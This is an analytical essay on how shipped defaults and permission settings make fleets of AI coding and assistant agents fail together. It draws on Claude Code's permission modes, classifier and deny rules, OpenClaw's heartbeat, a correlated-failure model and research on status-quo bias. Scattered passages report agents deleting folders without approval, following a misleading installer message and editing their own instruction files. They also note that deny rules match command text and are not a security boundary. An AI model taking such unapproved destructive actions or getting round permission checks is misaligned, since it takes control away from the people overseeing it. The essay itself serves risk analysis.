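# Vendor defaults and permission settings as a source of uniform behaviour in AI agents

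## The parts of a deployed agent and which of them the vendor sets

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task. It reads files, runs commands or sends messages, feeds the result back to the model, and repeats this until the task is done. Most people who use an agent install a finished product, and the vendor has already made most of the choices: which model to use, what standing instructions the model receives, which tools it has, and which actions need a person's approval. The *deployer* is the person or organisation that installs and runs the agent. A *default*, or shipped setting, is the value a choice has if the deployer changes nothing. A product's *fleet* is all its running copies, across all deployers.

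A default is mostly a convenience for a single user, but across a fleet it also makes agents more alike. If deployers don't change the settings, thousands of copies run with the same permissions and instructions, often on the same model, and any poor choice by the vendor affects all of them. The degree of uniformity varies between the parts of an agent, because vendors control some parts much more than others.

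### One command, from the model to the shell

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal. A developer might open it in a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history) and ask it to tidy up. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the agent's work as a loop in which the model evaluates the request, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its input. Here, the call names the Bash tool and the command `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder of old build output.

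The *harness* handles everything between that line of text and the missing folder. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines it as the software scaffold that manages context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow; other writers call it a framework or scaffolding. It handles the deletion roughly as follows.

1. Before each call to the model, the harness assembles the model's input: the system prompt, descriptions of the tools, any instruction files and the conversation so far. The tool settings already matter here. If the deployer has written a deny rule for the bare name `Bash`, the tool is absent from the input and the model has no shell to call.
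2. The weights, the model's trained parameters, turn that input into a command. No permission setting picks `rm -rf build` over some other way of deleting the same files.
3. The harness runs any hooks (scripts that the deployer attaches to fixed points in the loop), which can deny the call, force a prompt or skip it. It also checks the deployer's deny and ask rules. A broad deny rule beats a narrower allow rule, so nobody can carve an exception out of it.
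4. The permission mode applies. In the order that Anthropic gives for its developer kit, this comes before the allow rules, the stored rules that let a class of commands run without a prompt.
5. If the call survives, the shell runs it with whatever reach the process has, and the result goes back to the model.

At step 4, what happens to the same command depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode the developer sees a prompt unless an allow rule matches. In `acceptEdits` mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, `rm`, `mv`, `cp` and `sed` run without a prompt on any ordinary path inside the working directory. In `dontAsk` mode the harness refuses any call that would have needed a prompt. In `bypassPermissions` mode the deletion runs, because only a few actions, such as deleting the whole home folder, still prompt. In auto mode a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks the call.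 Its default rules allow local file operations in the working directory but block the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and the user's approval must name the specific thing at risk. "Tidy up" names no folder, so the classifier may block the deletion.

Step 2 matters more than it seems to, because permission rules match the text of the command. Anthropic gives the example of `find`, which can also delete files. A general allow rule for `find` cannot approve a `find` command that deletes. An exact rule can approve `find build -type f -delete`, but if the command contains a wildcard, as in `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, no saved rule can prevent the prompt. Anthropic also warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program. The effect of a setting therefore depends partly on which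 commands the model tends to write. Under the same settings, a developer would see different prompts from a model that usually deletes files with `find` than from one that uses `rm`.

### The layers

The first part is the model's weights, which are the same in every copy of one model version. The vendor is often also the model provider, as with Claude Code, but not always. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own devices, and its owner picks the model. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on OpenClaw, four with Kimi K2.5 and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Agents in one fleet can therefore run on different weights, and several products can use the same model version.

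The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that precedes the user's request in every session. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups it with training and scaffolding as a "system factor", a part of the agent that stays the same across contexts of use and can cause whole classes of incidents. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, but a deployer can append text to it and switch off a few pieces. For example, the documented `includeGitInstructions` setting, which defaults to true, controls the built-in instructions for commits and pull requests.

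The tool list determines which tools the model can call. The vendor supplies the built-in tools. The deployer removes some with deny rules and adds others, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data.

A *permission mode* determines which actions run immediately, which need approval and which the harness blocks. Claude Code takes a terminal session's starting mode from the command-line flag if there is one, otherwise from a settings file, and otherwise from its built-in default. That default is auto mode for interactive sessions in recent versions and Manual for scripted runs.

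*Permission scope* is the set of files, accounts, networks and credentials that the agent can reach. It determines how much damage an unchecked action can do. People often confuse it with the mode, which determines whether an action gets checked. By default, OpenClaw on a personal machine can access all local files, credentials and services. Shapira and colleagues instead put each agent on its own virtual machine and granted access to outside services one at a time. They allowed unrestricted shell use inside those machines, so their agents had a loose mode and a fairly tight scope.

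Some agents also have a schedule. Claude Code in a terminal waits for somebody to type. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat": every 30 minutes, unless the owner changes it, the software starts a turn and prompts the model to work through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. Owners can add jobs for set times as well. (In the study the scheduled tasks often failed to fire, so a shipped schedule and a working one are different things.)

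The last part is the files that a deployer may add. CLAUDE.md holds a project's notes for Claude Code, such as build commands, conventions and things to avoid. AGENTS.md serves the same purpose for several other coding tools. In OpenClaw, though, AGENTS.md and SOUL.md are among the workspace files that record the agent's persona and operating instructions, and the software includes them in the model's context on every turn. OpenClaw agents can edit these files themselves, so two agents that were identical at installation can come to differ without either owner choosing to change them.

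### What a deployer can change

Galster, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, went through the documentation of Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini and Codex and found eight configuration mechanisms, meaning eight ways for developers to tailor a tool to a project:

- Context files, Markdown text that the tool loads in every session (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, GEMINI.md).
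- Settings, files in JSON or TOML format that configure the tool's behaviour in a project.
- Skills, reusable knowledge and workflows that the agent can invoke.
- Subagents, specialised agents that work alongside the main loop in a context of their own.
- Commands, shortcuts with which a user triggers a prepared prompt.
- Hooks, scripts that run at particular points in the agent's life cycle.
- Rules, system-level instructions that steer the agent.
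- MCP, connections to external tools and data.

None of the five tools had all eight, and only context files and skills existed in all of them. Galster and colleagues counted only what a developer can store in the repository. Their count leaves out personal settings on a developer's own machine and employer policies, both of which can greatly change an agent's behaviour.

Of the eight mechanisms, context files, skills, commands and rules are mostly text for the model, and they alter what it is likely to propose. Settings and hooks can alter what the harness permits. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in CLAUDE.md shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. A team that writes "never delete anything without asking" in CLAUDE.md makes the model less likely to propose an unapproved deletion at step 2, but doesn't change what the harness permits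 at step 4. Since context files are by far the most common mechanism, and often the only one in a repository, a good deal of customisation probably leaves the permission defaults unchanged.

### Fixed, shipped, pinned and remote

The vendor fixes some settings in the product. In every mode, Claude Code runs commands on its read-only list (`ls`, `cat`, `grep` and so on) without a permission prompt. A deployer can add a rule against one of these commands but cannot edit the list. Auto mode pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total, and only Anthropic can change these limits.

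Shipped defaults are the values built into the program, which apply when nobody has set anything else. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* explains that installing Claude Code creates no settings file. Once files exist, the program looks for a value in the organisation's managed settings, then in the settings given on the command line, then in the developer's private file for the project, the team's shared file and the developer's general file. It uses the built-in value if none of these sets one. Answering a single prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again" is enough to make Claude Code create a settings file and write an allow rule into it. Over months, copies that began alike collect different rules.

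An administrator can also pin a setting for a whole organisation, for instance to turn off auto mode. Anthropic calls these managed settings, and developers can't override them, though in a few cases a stricter personal value still counts. A pinned setting may feel to a developer like one the vendor has fixed, but it is under vendor control only in a loose sense, because Anthropic decides which settings can be pinned and the employer decides whether to pin them.

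Finally, the vendor can change a deployed agent remotely. According to Anthropic's settings reference as of June 2026, Claude Code followed the "latest" release channel by default; a deployer could choose a "stable" channel about a week behind, or turn updates off. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its servers, and a new session then starts in Manual even if the developer's own settings file specifies auto. Such changes can be very visible. Ezell and colleagues cite the May 2025 change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot, after which Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, although no user had changed a setting.

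Only part of this counts as default behaviour. A value is a default if the deployer could have chosen another one and did not. The read-only list is not a default, because there was no other value to choose. A pinned setting is not one either, because somebody in the organisation chose it, and it is uniform only within that organisation. An update that gives a new starting mode to people who never set one changes the default. When a server overrides a mode that the developer selected, the result is not a default, because the vendor has overruled a choice. Persuading deployers to review their settings could therefore vary the defaults across a fleet, but it would not change the fixed parts.

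Changes also take effect at different speeds. Claude Code reloads most edits to its settings files during a session. It fetches server-managed settings at startup and then hourly, an interval Anthropic sets, so an organisation's policy can reach most open sessions within about an hour. A session left open for weeks can still run an outdated version, because a minimum-version rule stops an old copy from starting but does not end one that is already running. The table below describes Claude Code, except where it names OpenClaw.

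| Layer | Who sets it first | Who can change it | Does a change reach running copies at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model provider | Provider; the deployer can pick another model | An edit to the `model` setting waits for the next session; the `/model` command works at once |
| System prompt | Vendor | Vendor; the deployer can append text and switch off some parts | No, Claude Code rebuilds it on a restart or `/clear` |
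| Tool list | Vendor | Deployer, administrator | A deny rule that removes a tool counts from the next tool call |
| Permission mode | Vendor | Deployer, administrator; the vendor can withdraw auto mode | Switching by hand works at once; a new default waits for the next session |
| Permission scope | Vendor, within what the user's machine can reach | Deployer, administrator | Edits to permission rules do |
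| Schedule (OpenClaw) | OpenClaw's developers | Owner | An edited checklist counts from the next heartbeat |
| Instruction files | Deployer | Deployer; in OpenClaw the agent too | OpenClaw: next turn. CLAUDE.md: next session |

If a thousand developers in the deleted-folder example ask for a tidy-up in the same week, several hundred might lose a folder they needed. In every case, the same model would have proposed the deletion and the same permission mode would have allowed it. A different model might have only listed the candidates for deletion, and a different mode might have asked the developer for approval first. Counting the losses cannot show whether the copies acted alike because they share weights, because they share settings, or because of the two in combination, since in an ordinary fleet the model and the settings come together. To separate these explanations, tests must hold one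 constant and vary the other.

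## When identical settings lead to failures at the same time

Such a test also needs a measurable outcome, and "the copies acted alike" is too vague. It can mean that the copies have the same settings, respond to a situation in the same way, or fail on the same day, or only that the product fails often. Some of these can easily be true when others are not.

### Alike in what sense

Copies with the same settings can still respond differently. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, built the same simple agent on four models, with tools to search, fetch a text and answer, and ran it ten times on each of 200 questions. Over ten runs on one question, the agent took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 with Llama 3.1 70B. Part of this variety comes from sampling, because the models chose their words with some randomness. Yagubyan (2026),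 in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated identical requests to agents with a wider range of tools. The runs mostly used the same tools in the same order (an agreement score of 0.87) but agreed less on the inputs to those tools (0.69), which matter most in a deletion because they name the folder.

Copies can also respond identically without failing together. If every agent in a fleet stops and asks its user what to do when it meets an unfamiliar error, the fleet behaves uniformly and destroys nothing, although it may leave thousands of tasks idle overnight. Even a uniformly harmful response need not produce simultaneous failures. If each of 10,000 copies deletes the wrong folder once a year, on whatever day its own project happens to have a confusing layout, the fleet loses about 27 folders a day, without a spike.

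Finally, failures can coincide even in a product that rarely fails. A fleet of 10,000 that loses 5,000 folders on each of two days a year, and none on the others, has about the same average daily loss as the fleet that loses 27 every day. Conversely, an agent that fails a third of its tasks for reasons peculiar to each task has a high average failure rate but a very steady daily count of failures.

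Average failure rates can hide whether agents fail on the same tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares the same Qwen model in two harnesses on 570 test cases. The difference in average success was hard to distinguish from zero, yet 134 cases had different outcomes, with 75 succeeding only in one harness and 59 only in the other. A fleet of agents split between the two harnesses would fail about as often as a uniform one, but on more varied cases.

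### How correlation widens the count

Suppose that each of N copies fails with probability p during some period, say a day, and that r is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if the two always fail together. The number of failures then has a mean of Np and a variance of

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each of N copies of an agent fails with probability p, and the failures of any two copies have correlation r. The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of each copy's variance, p(1 − p), and the covariance of every ordered pair of copies, r·p(1 − p). There are N copies but N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so in a large fleet the covariances make up most of the variance even when r is small.

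If N = 10,000 and p = 1%, the mean is 100 failures a day whatever r is, so a vendor who tracked only the average could not tell a fleet with r = 0 from one with r = 0.1. With r = 0, the variance is 99 and the standard deviation about 10, so nearly every day has between 70 and 130 failures. With r = 0.1, the term in brackets is about 1,001, the variance about 99,000 and the standard deviation about 315.

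A count can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around a mean of 100 implies many quiet days and a few very bad ones. The formula does not determine how bad. Here are two fleets that both have p = 1% and r = 0.1:

- On about one day in eleven, a trigger reaches every copy, and each copy then fails with a probability of about 11%. On other days nothing fails. A bad day costs about 1,090 failures.
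- On nine days out of ten, about 100 copies fail independently. On almost all the remaining days none do, but on one day in a thousand all 10,000 fail.

Anybody planning for the worst day needs to know which fleet they have, and r won't tell them.

If copies in a fleet fail only when a shared trigger arrives, and each then fails with probability a, then r = (a − p)/(1 − p), which is close to a when failures are rare. So r is roughly the chance that a copy fails once the whole fleet has met the trigger. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents mishandled a fault in 49.7% of the runs where the test environment contained one, averaged over 16 models, and in none of the runs where it lacked one. If a fleet with p = 1% responded to a shared fault at that rate, r would be about 0.49 and the standard deviation about 700. This is a rough upper estimate,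 because it assumes that every copy meets the fault on the same day, and some of the mishandled faults in the tests did no damage.

Adding copies to the fleet does not eliminate the risk that many fail at once. As the number of copies N rises, the standard deviation of the share that fails approaches √(r·p(1 − p)), where p is each copy's probability of failure and r is the correlation between any two copies' failures. That is about 3.1% of the fleet when p = 1% and r = 0.1. If failures were independent, it would approach zero. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) derives a similar floor for expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) when all agents share one foundation model, because adding copies does not reduce their shared exposure to that model.

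The formula makes two simplifications that real fleets will violate. First, it assumes a single r for every pair of copies, as *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) also does for agents with the same base model and prompt. Real copies come in clusters, and two copies at the same employer probably fail together more often than two at different employers. Second, r measures how often copies fail together, but not whether one failure led to another. Finance distinguishes common exposure, where one shock hits many institutions at once, from contagion, where distress spreads from one institution to the next. A bad default is a common exposure, but if agents act on something they share, such as a market, one agent's mistake can trigger another's. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) models this case with trading agents, whose correlated errors compound over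 time.

Measuring r directly is possible but awkward. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of agents 6,000 retail and finance tasks, scored by fixed code. The second agent worked from the first one's output. When both ran the same model, one failed 39.4% of the tasks and the other 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%, which gives r = 0.92. When the second agent ran a different vendor's model, r was still 0.82. Some of this correlation may come from the first agent's errors passing to the second, but the same pattern appeared in set-ups where neither agent saw the other's work.

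Those values describe agents that have already received the same task, so they measure how alike copies respond, not how often copies meet the same situation. They also depend on the failure rates. At r = 0.92, the two agents failed together about 2.5 times as often as independence predicts. In the fleet with p = 1%, an r of only 0.1 makes a given pair fail together about 11 times as often. When Bhardwaj and colleagues swapped in a weaker model from the same vendor, r fell to 0.75, below the value for a different vendor, which they attribute to the weaker model's extra failures. The gap between the two arms was no longer significant on the odds ratio, which differences in failure rates distort less. It is therefore only safe to compare r between two fleets if they fail about equally often.

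### The argument in premises

The case against uniform defaults goes roughly like this.

1. Most deployers keep the shipped settings.
2. Those settings largely decide how a copy responds to a trigger.
3. Many copies meet the same trigger before anyone intervenes.

Therefore, shipped defaults cause correlated failure.

The argument also needs to assume that the response is harmful. A fleet of agents that stop and ask by default satisfies all three premises and loses no folders. The conclusion therefore holds only for certain defaults and triggers, and someone could accept it for a permissive mode but reject it for a cautious one.

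Usage records could refute the first premise if they showed that, for the setting in question, most sessions run on values the deployer chose. A survey showing that most teams customise their agent would be weak evidence, since a team can add a context file without changing the permission mode. People might also abandon the default and all copy the same popular configuration, which would make the premise false but leave the fleet just as uniform. The argument doesn't need most copies to keep the default, though. If only a fifth of a million copies keep a bad default, 200,000 copies still share it. The actual share is a separate empirical question, and it probably differs a lot between settings.

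The second premise would be refuted if one model, given the same trigger under several permission modes, prompts and tool lists, took harmful actions at nearly the same rate. Wide scatter among identically configured copies would also count against it. Mehta's results are mixed evidence. The runs varied, but many errors were shared: 61% of Claude's errors fell on questions where its runs followed at most two different paths and mostly arrived at a wrong answer, against 25% for Llama. Taking a majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by at most two points. Claude was the more consistent model and had the more uniform errors, which suggests that making agents more predictable might raise r even as it lowers p. But every run had the same settings, so the experiment can't show that the settings caused any of this.

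The third premise is that a trigger reaches many agents before anyone can stop it. Incident records would refute it if they showed that triggers are mostly local to one project, or that they spread over weeks while vendors react within a day. Anthropic can react quickly with its remote switch for auto mode, but a broken package release or an outage at a service that all copies call could spread faster. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which three monitoring agents from one model family misread a brief timeout as a hardware failure and cause an unnecessary switch to backup equipment. The timeout reaches all three at once, so nobody has time to step in. This premise seems to depend on circumstances more than the other two, and a test bench can't settle it because the experimenter decides which agents encounter the trigger.

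### Same or different weights, same or different settings

Suppose the installer of a popular package starts printing an error message one morning that wrongly recommends deleting the project's data folder, and thousands of agents read it. There are four versions of this scenario, one for each combination of two models and two permission modes. One mode allows deletions and the other asks first. The table gives made-up probabilities that an agent deletes the folder in each version.

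| What the outcome depends on | Model A, permissive | Model A, asks first | Model B, permissive | Model B, asks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings rather than weights | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Weights rather than settings | 80% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Settings as well as weights, each adding risk | 80% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Settings and weights only in combination | 80% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the vendor ships Model A in permissive mode, the real fleet loses 80% of the folders in every row.

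Which change reduces losses depends on the row. If settings alone determine the outcome, moving half the deployers to the mode that asks first cuts losses from 80% to about 43%, while moving half of them to Model B does nothing. If weights alone determine it, the effects are reversed. In the combination row, the two changes work equally well. That row is probably the closest match to an ordinary deletion, where the model has to propose the command and the harness has to allow it.

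The claim that settings rather than weights determine the outcome is much stronger than the claim that settings matter as well as weights. A large gap between the two models under the same settings refutes the stronger claim but is compatible with the weaker one, which requires only that changing the settings changes the outcome for a given model. The weaker claim is enough to support the argument that shared defaults lead to correlated failures, provided that the effect is large.

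This experiment is hard to run properly. The two models might each fail on 40% of triggers, but on different ones, so the experimenter has to record which triggers each combination fails, not only how many. Each combination also needs many repeats because identical runs vary so much, but *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that comparable studies ran each one only once or twice. Holding the settings constant is also difficult, since a system prompt tuned for one model may work badly for another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models, in which case no single number describes the effect of the settings.

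*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing which failures two configurations share. Four of the nine pairs that differed only in model version or only in harness had at least one failure mode in common, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs. But nine pairs is a small sample, and the other 181 include both pairs that shared a harness but not a model and pairs that shared neither, so the comparison can't separate the cells of the table.

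### Monoculture and shared components

This concern predates AI agents. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a crop of genetically similar plants, but the harm in the paper's model doesn't require a shared failure of that kind. Two firms each hire one candidate, in random order, and each can use its own human ranking or a shared algorithmic ranking that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second may have to take the algorithm's runner-up, whereas a separate ranking would have given it a new assessment of the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings err, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better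 by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

A deployer who sensibly keeps a default that beats anything she would have configured herself is only partly like a firm that uses the same hiring algorithm as its rivals. Those firms lose out because they compete for the same candidates, and agents in different companies rarely compete so directly. The loss may also be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a bound on it in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. That result offers little reassurance about a misleading error message that reaches a whole fleet of agents, which is much more like a pathogen spreading through a single-variety crop.

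In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea from identical systems to systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that such systems, once deployed, will fail the same people more often. They measure this by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent, so a ratio of 1 means no excess. In the first experiments, they trained simple classifiers either on the same data points or on separate samples from the same source. Training on the same points generally raised the ratio, while the error rates were nearly identical.

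Their results for shared foundation models were mixed. With images, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from CLIP, a shared vision model, contrary to the prediction. With text, they adapted the language model RoBERTa in three ways. Training only a new final layer on top of the frozen model gave the most homogeneous failures, as predicted. But a method that left 99.92% of the parameters unchanged gave about the same homogeneity as one that adjusted all of them. So the way developers adapted the shared model affected how homogeneous the failures were, and the share of weights in common predicted this poorly. This loosely supports the idea that settings matter as well as weights, but these models were classifiers, and the researchers adapted them by further training, not through prompts or permissions.

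The fullest account of how agents might fail at the same time is in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues. They expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, which then share failure modes, security vulnerabilities and biases, and they think overlapping training data could make this worse. A later passage on documentation also mentions shared tools, dependencies and processes, but their account does not include vendor settings. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) provides some support for the focus on models. In its coordination games, language models' choices were much more alike than people's even when nobody had a reason to agree, and people were far better at choosing differently when the game called for it.

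*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which is about groups of models that vote on whether an infrastructure change is safe, assumes correlated failure among models that share settings such as a prompt template or document collection, or that belong to the same model family. This is a cautious design assumption, and the paper allows a lower estimate where calibration data support one.

The remedy depends on what caused the failures. Hammond and colleagues recommend diversifying agents and their underlying models, monitoring for correlated behaviour, and deploying new technologies and model updates gradually. If settings contribute, a change to a default needs the same gradual release as a new model. Diversifying models would also protect less than it appears to, because two products built on different models could still delete the same folders on the same morning if both models tend to follow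 the installer's advice and both products allow the deletion.

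## Why shipped settings stay in place, and where they do not

Most research on whether people keep defaults is about pensions, insurance and organ donation, not software. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ran some of the earliest experiments in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They asked 486 students to make hypothetical decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students had inherited money and had to pick one of four investments. Others had inherited a portfolio, much of it already in one of the four, and were told that moving it would cost almost nothing. Students chose an investment more often when it was the one already in place.

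*Status-quo bias* is the tendency to keep the current option more often than one's preferences would predict. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if 25% of people would choose an option from a neutral list of four, 38.5% choose it when it is the current one. The bias grew with the length of the list and shrank when people had a strong preference. Both findings suggest that the bias is large among people who deploy agents, because agents have many settings and few deployers have firm opinions about them. The result has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting status quo bias*, Xiao, Lam and colleagues (2021) repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios in two pre-registered experiments with just over 300 participants each. They found strong support for the bias in three, including one about investment, but not in one about the colour of a car.

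Real choices show a similar pattern. Samuelson and Zeckhauser examined the health plans of about 9,000 Harvard employees, of whom only around 3% switched in a typical year. To test whether people stayed because they liked their plans, the researchers compared new employees, who had no plan to keep, with colleagues of the same age who had enrolled before 1980. Among those aged 42 to 51, 22.7% of the new employees chose Blue Cross, the long-established plan, against 43.1% of the old ones. For the old employees' choices to come close to the new employees', about ten times as many people would have had to switch as actually did.

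A default can persist without any bias, however, if most people would have chosen it anyway. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) cites an organ-donation study in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose with nothing preselected. Nearly all of the 82% would probably have agreed without the default. But 58% kept the default of not donating, although the neutral condition suggests that only about 21% wanted it. The argument about correlated failure depends only on persistence, because copies that keep a bad setting share it whatever their owners' reasons. The reasons matter for predicting which settings will change.

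### Effort, recommendation and reference point

Effort is one of three causes psychologists usually give for default effects. Keeping a shipped setting takes no work, while changing it means finding it, learning what the alternatives do and editing something. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that keeping the current option can be rational when the analysis would take more effort than a better choice is worth.

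Shipped settings also stay in place because people tend to read a default as advice from whoever set it. They follow it less when they distrust that person. A developer who has just installed an agent has some reason to think the vendor knows the product better than she does.

The last explanation is that the default serves as a reference point. People compare the alternatives with what they already have and weigh losses more heavily than gains, so the drawbacks of switching look larger than the benefits. This can't be the whole explanation, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in questions that mentioned no gains or losses. They also point to regret, since people tend to regret something they did more than something they left alone. A developer who switched off permission prompts and then lost a folder would probably blame herself, but if she had kept the shipped settings,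 she could blame the vendor.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 comparisons, with 73,675 participants, between a group that had to opt in to something and a group that had to opt out of it. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points on average where the choice was yes or no. This is a large effect for so small a change, and a check for unpublished studies suggested that the average was, if anything, too low.

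The spread matters at least as much as the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant positive effect, ten found none and two found that the default made people less likely to choose that option. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation between results. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design involved each of the three causes. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, and in consumer choices. After adjusting for these factors, about 92% of the remaining variation still reflected real differences between studies. *The Limits of Defaults* also notes that recent work has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early studies. The 27-point average is therefore not a reliable forecast for a particular agent setting.

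Effort made no measurable difference in the pooled data, which is odd given how often people cite it as a reason defaults persist. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that this is because experimenters rarely varied it. Opting out in a study usually means ticking a box, but in real life the effort can differ greatly, as when Chile replaced a tick-box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. Changing an agent's settings can take anything from a single keypress to a script that the deployer has to write and test, so we can infer little about them from the null result.

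A bigger difference between these studies and an installed agent is that every participant knew there was a choice to make. Samuelson and Zeckhauser remark that in daily life a person may never notice that there is a decision, which makes the status quo even more likely to prevail. Most of an agent's settings are decisions that a user may never notice.

### Software with hundreds of settings

Server software is a closer comparison. Xu, Jin and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!* (2015), counted how many real installations had changed each parameter from its default. Their main source was a commercial storage system whose maker records every customer's settings. They checked the results against configuration files that users of the Apache web server and the MySQL database had posted online.

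| Software | Installations | Parameters studied | Set by more than half of users | Set by fewer than 1% of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial storage system | Many thousands | 412 | 6.1% | 54.1% |
| Apache | 168 | 90 | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| MySQL | 260 | 221 | 10.0% | 49.8% |

Most people in this sample are professional administrators, who should be more willing to change settings than the average user. People often post their files online because something has gone wrong, so the Apache and MySQL rows may overstate how much people customise. Even so, in all three products most users had changed only a small minority of the parameters.

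Xu and colleagues accept that users keep defaults partly because the defaults are good, but they also examined 620 configuration problems that users had reported. Among the errors for which they had the settings, users had wrongly kept a default in 94 of 207 cases for the storage system and 24 of 45 for MySQL. For example, Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data across many machines, by default put its data folders in each machine's temporary directory, so the data vanished when the machine restarted. One user lost data this way on a dozen machines, and Cloudera, a company that supports Hadoop, described the mistake as common. Each cluster lost its data at its own restart, so this default harmed many deployers in the same way without a spike in losses on any one day.

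Two inspectors labelled each parameter according to whether it had a visible effect, such as turning on backups, or controlled something internal. Users changed those with visible effects far more often. Every MySQL user in the sample, for instance, had left the block size of one internal cache at 1,024 bytes. A few parameters, between 1.8% and 7.8% of the total, were changed by nearly everyone, often because they described the local machine and the vendor could not have guessed the right values.

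### What developers commit to repositories

The largest count of agent configuration comes from Galster and colleagues, whose eight mechanisms the first section listed. They started from GitHub projects that were created before 2024, were still active in mid-2025 and had several contributors, then removed tutorials and other material that wasn't really software. Of the remaining 32,564 repositories, 2,853 (8.8%) contained files that configure an agent, such as CLAUDE.md or a settings folder.

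The 29,711 projects with no committed agent configuration (91%) include some whose contributors use no agent and some whose contributors do. The premise concerns only the second group, but the files don't show which projects belong to it, so 91% is not necessarily the share of projects that run agents on shipped settings.

Context files such as CLAUDE.md appeared in 2,586 of the 2,853 repositories (90.6%). Most repositories had just one such file, often with no other mechanism. Only 158 repositories (5.5%) defined any skills and 131 (4.6%) any subagents, and most of these had one or two. Of the 601 skills, 514 were only text, without scripts or supporting files. Rules were common in Cursor (72.8% of its repositories), as were settings files in Gemini (62.3%). Apart from these cases and context files, no mechanism appeared in more than 20% of the repositories for Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor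 or Gemini. Codex had too few repositories to judge.

So most of this customisation does not change the harness, perhaps because a page of notes is much easier to write than a hook. Galster and colleagues suggest the same reason, and also that the other mechanisms are new.

Repositories don't show developers' personal settings, and a file in a repository doesn't prove that anyone uses the tool. Of the 2,853 repositories, 72.1% also had commits that an AI tool had visibly helped to write, which is a lower bound. The sample consists of established open-source projects as of February 2026, and companies may behave differently.

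A settings file committed to a repository also works much like a shipped setting for most of the people it affects, except that it comes from a colleague and covers one project. When one contributor commits the file, it applies to anyone else who opens the project with that tool, and most of them will never have thought about it. The median project in the sample had 41 contributors.

### Permission prompts

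Usage data from Anthropic show that many users do change permission settings. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published that February, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions ran the agent with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual increase as a steady build-up of trust, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the product to suit a preference for independence.

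This is evidence against the premise, but it is easy to read too much into it. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have been a very heavy user, opening about five a day. Some of the rise may also be because people who dislike prompts and turn them off early might be more likely to keep using the product. Even among the heaviest users, more than half of sessions, on these figures, ran with at least some manual approval.

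Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Each user may drift away from the default over months while the fleet as a whole stays close to it, because so many copies belong to newcomers. If growth slows, the average copy will be further from the shipped setting, even if users drift no faster than before.

Experienced users were still paying attention: they interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something looks wrong, which can easily be too late for an action like deleting a folder.

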